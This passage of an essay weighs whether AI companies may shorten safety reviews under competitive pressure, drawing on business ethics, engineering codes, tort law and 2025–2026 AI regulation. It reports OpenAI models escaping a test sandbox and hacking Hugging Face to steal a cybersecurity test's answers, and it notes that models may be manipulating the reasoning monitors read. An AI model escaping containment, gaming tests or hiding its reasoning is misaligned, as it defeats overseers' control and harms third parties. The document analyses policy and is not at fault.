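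Futurism replied that Anthropic had dropped its core safety commitment and might be going the way of its rivals. This criticism has some force, because a promise to stop regardless of competitors is most useful when competitors are rushing ahead, and Kaplan gave competitors "blazing ahead" as a reason for not making one. The record up to then also suggested that acting alone was practical. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stronger protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for a general agreement, and it described the cost to the company as reasonable. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen".

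Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. The earlier warnings mean that Anthropic didn't spring a new condition on the public, but also that the old promise was weaker than it sounded.

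The better defence is that a company that won't keep a promise should say so before the promise comes due. Anthropic rewrote its rules openly and months ahead, which is very different from skipping a required test. But its remaining promises to delay depend on its own judgment of how close and how careful its rivals are, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell.

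### Whether the premises hold

Every frontier developer can make this argument about itself. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help. All three companies may be right about the pressure they face, but they can't all be the careful company whose lead makes everyone safer, and each is judging itself. If each keeps pace because it distrusts the other two, none will slow down, even if all three would prefer to.

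A careful company also may not use its lead as it promised. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. This concern applies even if Amodei is sincere. Investors who have paid for rapid growth will expect it, which makes slowing down harder just when the company finally has a lead that would let it do so.

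Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and its decision not to release a model in 2022 is one known example. This is reassuring about his intentions, but it counts against the third premise. If Anthropic repeatedly held back and is now winning, holding back did not permanently give rivals the lead. One company's success can't settle the matter, though, because we are less likely to hear from companies that held back and failed.

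The first premise, that somebody will build the technology anyway, is an old kind of excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), whose examples include a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise do it. If the replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing the job doesn't change how many weapons there are. But the replacement may be less able or start later, and a refusal may influence other people.

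AI companies are only partly replaceable too. Suppose a careful company leaves the race, and rivals take up 80% of its work but are one and a half times as dangerous per unit of work. Leaving removes one unit of risk and adds 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 units, so total risk rises. If rivals take up only half the work, they add 0.75 units, and total risk falls. Leaving raises the risk only if the share of work rivals take up, multiplied by their relative danger, exceeds one. This calculation omits the company's influence on others, which favours staying, and its effect on the speed of the whole field. Amodei's admission that a leading company accelerates the field suggests that rivals would not replace all of what it does.

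Glover also described a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits could each steal one villager's lunch. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. OpenAI's clause invites a similar mistake because it depends on whether one company's weaker safeguards would "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. Several companies could each conclude that their own would not, and together raise the risk a great deal.

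### Leaving the race and finishing a review

The argument is strongest against a careful company leaving the field, or stopping for a year while less careful companies continue. Either choice could lose the company researchers, revenue and influence with governments. The argument is weaker against finishing a review, which usually takes days or weeks while the company continues to compete.

A short delay could still matter if the lead is valuable enough. In the earlier example, the four-week review left society $17m better off. Suppose having this careful company in front is worth $10bn to society, through its influence on everyone else. If the delay creates a one in 500 chance of losing that position, the expected loss is $20m, which exceeds the $17m gain and makes the review a mistake.

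But a serious accident would also endanger the company's position. The review had a 5% chance of catching a fault that would do $500m of permanent harm. If releasing the model with that fault had a one in ten chance of ruining the company's reputation for care, and therefore its influence, then skipping the review would carry a one in 200 chance of losing the position. That is an expected loss of $50m, which makes the review worthwhile again, by $47m. These numbers are invented, and others could give a different answer. A company about to run out of money, or one whose reviews took six months each, would face a much larger risk from delay. But if a careful company's leadership is worth more to society, society also loses more when an unreviewed model destroys that leadership.

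## The case that review comes first whatever rivals do

In both arguments so far, a company may trade review for other benefits. People who put review first see it as a condition of release, like the roadworthiness test a taxi must pass. A taxi firm can book the test earlier or find a faster garage, but it can't put an untested car on the road because a rival has. OpenAI already applies this kind of rule to models rated High, which it may not deploy until it has sufficiently minimised their risks.

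On this view, a company must answer certain questions about harm to outsiders before it sells a product, and it can't answer any of them by pointing to a rival's launch date. The view doesn't specify how long a review should take.

### What competition permits

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath does not object to hard competition. He argues that much of ordinary morality exists to stop people from making one another worse off as they pursue their own interests, and that competition is deliberately exempt from part of that morality. When one petrol station cuts its price, the station across the road has to follow, and both earn less. Both would earn more if they agreed on a high price, but the law forbids that because drivers benefit from the competition.

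Competing hard is therefore permissible because it benefits people outside the contest, and the permission covers only conduct that does so. Heath compares athletes who train with athletes who take steroids. Both pressure their rivals to do the same, but training usually improves an athlete's health, while steroids seriously damage it.

Pushing costs onto outsiders fails this test, and Heath counts threats to safety among those costs, alongside pollution and congestion. A firm that cuts a corner like this hasn't made anything more cheaply, because other people bear part of the cost. Its rivals then come under pressure to do the same. In Hungary in 1994, paprika makers ground old paint, much of it lead-based, into the spice to improve its colour. So many did it that officials had to take all the country's paprika off the shelves.

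Heath's account lets an AI company undercut its rivals or drive them out of business with a better model, but it doesn't let the company treat money saved by exposing strangers to an unchecked danger as a fair competitive gain. His list of duties in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) starts with minimising negative externalities, the economists' term for harms and other costs that fall on outsiders. If the company in the earlier four-week example skipped the review and released a faulty model, 80% of the harm would fall on other people. Heath also rules out gaming, which means doing something that a rule's wording allows but its purpose doesn't. Calling a new model an "update" to avoid a test would be a clear case.

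Heath thinks managers are usually best placed to tell whether a strategy lowers costs or moves them onto others. But a manager who releases a model without a review can't tell, so the company needs the review to find out whether launching early is fair competition.

Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that the theory fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition, and that in real markets it requires either too much or too little. Steinberg (2017) objects in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that it doesn't apply to real markets. Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably stop any company from obeying all his rules in the near term. The criticism matters for AI because every useful model creates some risk for outsiders, and a duty to "minimise" risk doesn't specify how much is acceptable. A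 company still needs something like a capability threshold to decide which risks are serious enough to stop a launch.

### The poker player's defence

Albert Carr defended the opposite view in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. He compared business to poker, where nobody condemns a player for bluffing. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, quotes his main claims that business has "game ethics", that its rules are the laws of the land, and that an executive who refuses to bluff is "at a heavy disadvantage". A teaching outline of Carr's article shows that his argument relies heavily on what business people already do. He argues that their practices are legitimate because most of them accept these practices and companies need them to survive.

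Carr's view would let an AI company skip any review that the law doesn't require. This view has some merit. Every frontier developer knows that its rivals want to launch first, and a company that sets itself extra rules may mainly help the companies that don't. If the public wants more care, legislators can require it.

Kirkpatrick replies that the law can permit immoral conduct, and that business isn't a game because a company earns money by satisfying customers, not by defeating an opponent. The second point does little to support review, since customers may well want the unreviewed model. A stronger objection to Carr's comparison of business to poker is that poker players win money only from people who chose to play, while a criminal can use an AI model to steal the savings of someone who never agreed to take part.

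In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) argues that a professional role can't ordinarily make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. He sets out six pairs of easily confused arguments. In each pair, one claim may be true but justifies little, while the other would justify a lot but is false. His example is a campaign strategist who smears an opponent. Four of the pairs adapt well to an AI launch.

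| May be true, but justifies little | Would justify much more, if true |
|---|---|
| People expect AI companies to rush | The people at risk have agreed to the rush |
| The rules allow the company to skip the review | Fair play allows the company to skip the review |
| The launch does more good than harm in total | The launch leaves nobody worse off on balance |
| If the company waits, a rival will release something similar | If the company waits, a rival will do something worse |

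Applbaum finds fair play the most promising defence for at least some harsh tactics. People who willingly benefit from a shared scheme should carry their part of its burdens, so a company that competes for customers can hardly complain when it loses some. This reasoning doesn't extend to bystanders who never chose to take part. The argument in the last row is harder to dismiss because a less careful rival may really exist. Applbaum accepts that harming someone could be permissible if refusing would defeat the purpose of the refusal, but he thinks adversarial professions typically don't meet that condition.

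Applbaum also acknowledges how much his argument depends on his moral theory. He believes that anyone who imposes a burden on other people owes each of them a reason they could reasonably accept. If morality were only a matter of adding up benefits and burdens, he writes, there would be no deep objection to an adversarial institution in which the two were equal. Much of the disagreement with the argument about careless rivals depends on whether morality is only such a sum. Someone who adds up total risk can regard the harm from one unreviewed launch as acceptable, while Applbaum would ask what reason the company could give the people harmed.

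### What engineers owe the public

The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, opens its *Code of Ethics for Engineers* with a duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The duty to serve an employer or client faithfully comes fourth, and the code makes no exception for clients whose competitors build to a lower standard. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

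NSPE applied this to a case in which an organisation had overruled two engineers. The state regulator apparently already knew of the dispute, but NSPE still wanted a formal presentation of the facts, findings and recommendations. The engineers didn't need the organisation's consent for this if they believed that life or property was in danger.

The code applies to individuals because, as NSPE notes, real people do the work and set companies' policies. A similar duty at an AI company would fall on the people who run the tests and sign the reports. A chief executive couldn't cancel that duty, even if they had no power to stop the launch.

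The comparison is imperfect because most people who train AI models aren't licensed engineers, and AI standards are far less detailed than those for bridge design. The duty to refuse substandard work is weaker without an agreed standard, but people can still speak up about a danger.

### When a whole industry is careless

A company might say that it reviews its models as carefully as anyone else in the industry. An American appeals court rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day, and four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but neither tug received it. The only radios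 on board were the masters' own, and they weren't working.

Most operators didn't supply radios, so the owner could claim to have followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole trade may be less careful than it should be, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. Courts still cite the ruling, as a federal court in Wisconsin did in 2023 in a case against Caterpillar.

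By the same reasoning, a test can still be necessary even if every AI company skips it. Hand also gave a narrower reason, which may fit AI better. He found no general custom among tug operators, since one line supplied radios and the others left it to their crews. He wrote that in such a case the operators who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". On that view, the fact that nine companies have published capability thresholds would count against a frontier developer that had none.

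Hand also didn't excuse the tugs on the ground that sound barges would probably have survived the gale. He thought a master shouldn't put his tow "to every test which she will survive". A company that releases early because its monitoring will probably catch any trouble takes a similar risk.

The ruling is a less certain guide to how much testing an AI company should do. Several weeks of tests cost far more than a radio. The court also had good evidence that the forecast would have made a difference, because the master of the *Montrose* said he would have taken shelter if he had received it. After an AI accident, it may be much harder to show that a longer review would have found the fault.

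### Rules that give way under pressure

Suppose a hypothetical company launches twenty models. Before twelve of the launches, no rival is close and the company is happy to finish its reviews. Before the other eight, a rival is about to launch and the company is tempted to stop early. A rule to finish the review "unless a rival is about to launch" would never prevent a skipped review, because the company would have finished the twelve reviews anyway and the rule exempts the other eight.

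Managers judge differently under pressure. In a quiet month they can think about which tests matter, but in the week a competitor announces its model, they have a strong financial incentive to conclude that the remaining tests don't. This is a reason to commit to review in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

OpenAI's clause on rivals' conduct has conditions, which makes it better than a blanket exception. But it still lets OpenAI loosen its requirements when it has the most to gain from doing so.

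In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects some people to be upset that Anthropic has moved away from "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

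This supports the argument for fixed rules, but it also shows that a company has little power to bind itself. Anthropic's promise lasted nearly two and a half years, but the company was able to rewrite it. Odysseus, by contrast, stayed at the mast because other people had tied him there and had orders to ignore him. A promise to finish each review is at least easier to keep than the one Anthropic dropped, because a review takes far less time than a pause in development.

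### Practical objections

Reviews miss faults, as OpenAI's tests did with its long-running model. Hand wrote that barges need pumps because a gale can open up weak spots "which no diligence can discover". But owners still have to inspect their barges. Monitoring after release similarly helps with the faults that a review misses, but it doesn't justify letting through the ones a review would have caught. If a test never finds anything useful, the company should remove it from the rules well before the next launch.

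The company has some control over how long a review takes. It can start tests earlier, hire more testers or wait for the recommendation before announcing a date. People who put review first can also accept a short one. In the earlier example where half the harm was reversible, the fourth week of testing wasn't worthwhile. A company in that position could make three weeks its standard, as long as it decided before it knew what its rivals were doing.

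A more serious danger is that review becomes a ritual. The owners of the barges in *The T.J. Hooper* had examined the pumps, but the court called the examinations "perfunctory" and believed that proper ones would have prevented the loss. An AI company can likewise run its usual tests, fill in the forms and approve every model. One rough check is whether reviews ever change anything. If fifty in a row have led to no delay, no new safeguard and no dropped feature, the committee probably has little influence on releases.

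Reviewers can also block useful products. People will blame reviewers for approving a dangerous model, but few will know that a delayed one would have helped them. People can also use safety arguments to protect their own interests. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once banned competitive bidding and defended the ban as protection against cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, and NSPE's code now allows engineers to compete on price without changing their duty to the public.

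An AI company could reduce this danger by letting reviewers stop a launch only over serious harm to outsiders, and by requiring them to name the harm and the evidence that would satisfy them. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the decision should go to someone more senior, because approving the launch automatically would reward a product team for withholding information from them.

### Hard cases

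Suppose criminals are using a flaw in a company's AI agent to empty people's bank accounts. Engineers have a fix, but the normal review takes two weeks. Here, delay itself harms outsiders, so the main reason for requiring reviews is also a reason to act quickly. If the company can switch the agent off, it should do so and test the fix properly. If hospitals depend on the agent, switching it off might do more harm than the flaw. Someone who puts review first can accept an emergency procedure for this, provided the company wrote it beforehand. It might work like this:

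- A named official outside the product team declares the emergency and records the reason.
- The reason must be harm that the current system is doing or is about to do.
- The company releases the fix and nothing else.
- Testers first check that the fix works and doesn't weaken other safeguards, even if they have only a few hours.
- The company completes the full review within two weeks or withdraws the change.

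Without the limit on what it can release, a company in a hurry could launch a whole new model on the grounds that it includes the fix.

Suppose a rival will release a more dangerous model tomorrow, and a careful company needs another week to finish its review. Releasing today usually wouldn't stop the rival, so the public would face two hazardous models. An early launch could still prevent some accidents by drawing users away from the rival's model. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals could keep using the model with weaker safeguards even if honest customers left.

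The rival's launch may still be relevant to the review. If its model already gives anyone detailed help with a dangerous task, the careful company's model may add less risk, and the reviewers may be able to finish sooner. But they have to check that the two models are comparable. A defender of review could accept an early release if the company had good evidence that releasing early would prevent more harm to outsiders than it caused. Lost sales aren't evidence of that. An exception for competitive pressure alone would cover nearly every launch, because companies almost always face it.

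A company deserves more sympathy if it has enough cash for three weeks, the review takes four, and forty people will lose their jobs if it waits. Heath distinguishes between a justification, which makes an act right, and an excuse, which only reduces the blame for a wrong one. He accepts that competitive pressure may excuse misconduct but denies that it can justify it. We might therefore judge this company's founders less harshly for skipping the review than we would the managers of a rich company, and still think they should have waited.

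Insolvency also gives the owners a reason to gamble, because their company has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster, while a healthy company would have its own value at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unreviewed launch has a 95% chance of making the company worth $20m and a 5% chance of bankrupting it by doing $500m of harm to outsiders. The owners will get nothing if they wait, so launching is worth $19m to them on average, but it exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $25m.

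A company short of money has options other than skipping review. It could launch without the riskiest feature, sell to a few closely supervised customers or look for a buyer. If none of these works, it will probably have to close, as companies with good products and too little money often do. Its founders may object that closing would leave the market to less careful companies, but if they skipped review to stay in business, their own company would be less careful too.

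## The case for rules that bind every competitor

People who want binding rules think no company should have to choose between finishing a safety review and staying in business. They accept much of the last two arguments, agreeing that outsiders deserve protection from an unreviewed model and that a company that provides it may lose its place in the market to one that doesn't. They would require every competitor to do the review, so that nobody gains by skipping it.

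In the earlier four-week example, the company lost $80m by waiting, and $72m of that went to rivals. If the rivals also had to spend four weeks on reviews, impatient customers would have few other places to go, and the company's cost of waiting would fall towards $8m. If none of the harm could be undone, the review was worth $10m to the company, so it would now choose to do the review. If half the harm could be undone, the review was worth only $5m to the company, and it would still prefer to skip it. Making the company pay for all the harm would then lead it to do the review, because the review would be worth $25m to it.

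The two cases need different rules. A company comparing $10m with $8m will wait as long as it trusts its rivals to wait, so reliable information about them may be enough. A company comparing $5m with $8m gains by cheating even when everyone else waits, so the rule needs penalties. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies that term to the whole AI race. Altman describes something closer to the first case when he says pacing more capable models is in everyone's interest.

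### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a joint request to the US government. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

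The statement's signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say society may need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

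They were writing about the speed of AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't mention how long a company should test a product before launch. A law requiring a month of testing before every release could barely slow research, and launch reviews could stay just as rushed during a research slowdown. The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel unable to be as careful as they would like, but it gives much less support to any particular rule about reviews.

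In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the petition on the first day, almost a quarter of them anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 a day later, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer's August 4 statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), puts the number above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies.

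The signatories' seniority is more impressive than their number. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, which matters because the plan depends on every competitor taking part.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that a bridge would close at once if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied that the statement was deliberately vague so that people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger is. That was probably a sensible way to collect signatures, but it left the government with little to act on.

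GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed a more definite scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and tell the others, who would pause related work. All would resume only when they had adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under this scheme, a company would lose less by reporting a danger because its rivals would also have to pause, but it could still avoid the pause by testing badly.

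### OpenAI's calls for shared limits

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a technical reason for common limits. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. If a company can't tell how a model will behave, a few more weeks of the same tests may not help much. Pachocki concludes that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale up their systems.

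He wants commitments like OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Although he strongly supports common rules, he doesn't treat their absence as permission to carry on. Until they exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, as it had already done with some of its work that summer.

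Pachocki is also unusually frank about why OpenAI keeps going. The company directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, yet he stresses that he isn't calling a great acceleration "the right collective action". A chief scientist leading his company towards something he doesn't recommend for the whole field is a clear example of the problem that binding rules are supposed to solve. A critic could fairly answer that nobody is forcing OpenAI to stay at the frontier.

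Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, objects that Pachocki's plan needs specifics and that it came days after OpenAI launched Astra with confident claims about its capabilities and alignment. The first objection is more serious. Pachocki names three possible kinds of enforcer but doesn't choose one or say what tests a model would have to pass.

In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, and wrote in it that AI could conceivably bring a very large number of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on how capable AI may become. Any such limit needs a measurement that works across companies. Prediction scores would be an obvious candidate, but regulators can compare them only if every company tests on the same text, and OpenAI tested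 on its own code. The scores are also a poor guide to whether a model would attack somebody's computers.

### The White House Accord

In a September letter, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The companies would negotiate it together, and outsiders could verify it. The legislators thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but they didn't see the framework as a replacement for law.

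The companies signed something looser that month. On September 29, President Trump and six executives put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

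1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

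OpenAI already had much of this, including a board committee that oversees safety. The outside auditor is the biggest addition, since OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company decide whether a release needed external testing. But none of the four layers requires the auditor to finish before a launch or gives the auditor the power to stop one.

The accord sets no limit on speed and has no penalties, so for now a signatory that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Amodei's description fits better, because the text leaves room for later laws and commits the companies to meet regularly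 to set standards. The accord also brought in xAI.

The government also offers to test models itself. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme that lets companies submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that waits for the results can lose time to one that never submits its model, the same problem that supporters of binding rules started with.

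### What the law already requires

Some reviews are no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists a law in Illinois and describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

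| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with over $500m in annual revenue | Much the same large developers | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties by the time of release | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the new model's risk assessment | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, and assess and reduce its serious risks |
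| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework legally binding and forbids misleading statements about compliance, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. The framework has to address catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1bn of damage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California trusts companies to design their safety practices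 and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, and has public bodies verify their claims.

In California, a company now breaks the law if it omits a test its framework requires. It can still shorten the test, narrow it or overrule the safety committee if its framework allows that. It can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

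The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally went further. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to what people who put review first want. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced the prohibition with duties much like California's. They also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

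The European rules come closest to requiring a real review before launch. Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and in most cases to use independent outside evaluators. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

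OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must comply with the Act anyway. Each company still decides what is acceptable, as under OpenAI's framework, but the Commission can question that decision and order the company to restrict or withdraw its model. Such an order would worry a company in a hurry more than most fines, because the company could lose the market it had rushed to enter.

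These rules do little about start-ups that build products on other companies' models. SB 53 and RAISE do not cover such start-ups, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models usually do not apply to them, although other parts of the AI Act cover sensitive uses such as hiring.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman said was its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against harmful behavior by the model, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

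Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

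OpenAI said it did not skip review, because the model went through the full process and the Safety Advisory Group confirmed the finding on autonomy. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on substitute tests. It settled the meaning of its own rule in a document released with the product, when a stricter reading would have been expensive. The Midas Project rightly argued that a company should clarify an ambiguous rule before the launch that depends on it.

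Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The state might still struggle to prove a violation. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so an ambiguous framework gives a company some protection against a charge of misleading the public. The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

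California took its biggest step over the Hugging Face attack, not a product launch. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and his office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after deliberately leaving out protections that it gives its public models. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI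 over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. A company that skips a review can therefore face a government lawsuit without breaking any rule written for AI, just as it can face lawsuits from users' families. The case also shows a gap in any rule that applies only before public release. OpenAI has said that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it never intended to release, so a pre-launch review requirement would never have applied to it.

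### Who gets to write the rules

Critics worry, with some evidence, about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the language of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. In August, Nolan (2026) reported that Washington was keeping its testing framework private after discussing it with the biggest companies, and that smaller AI developers were unhappy. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

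Big companies can benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, or from rules too weak to change anything. In California and New York, the $500m revenue threshold deals with much of the first danger. Weak rules look like the more serious danger, because both states dropped stronger provisions before their laws took effect.

Supporters reply that even a weak law is harder to escape than a company's own promise, and *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. The first-step argument depends on those later laws being stronger. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a federal proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July. If Congress adopted it and did not replace the state laws with anything comparable,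 a company could again skip its own review without breaking a law written for AI.

### Agreements between competitors

An agreement between rivals to slow down may itself be illegal. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July statement. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to launch their next models a month later, customers would lose a month of competition. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

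This is a good argument against private deals and for legislation. American companies may lobby together for a rule, and a legislature may require what competitors couldn't lawfully agree among themselves. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by agreeing on which tests a model should pass and letting each developer choose its own launch date, so that they still compete to finish the tests sooner.

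### Developers in other countries

Rules in California can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down would give China the lead, since its open-weight models are closing the gap, according to Axios. The July signatories asked for an international effort for this reason. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks it would be enough to begin with the United States and China. Other experts have suggested a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side can check the other's compliance.

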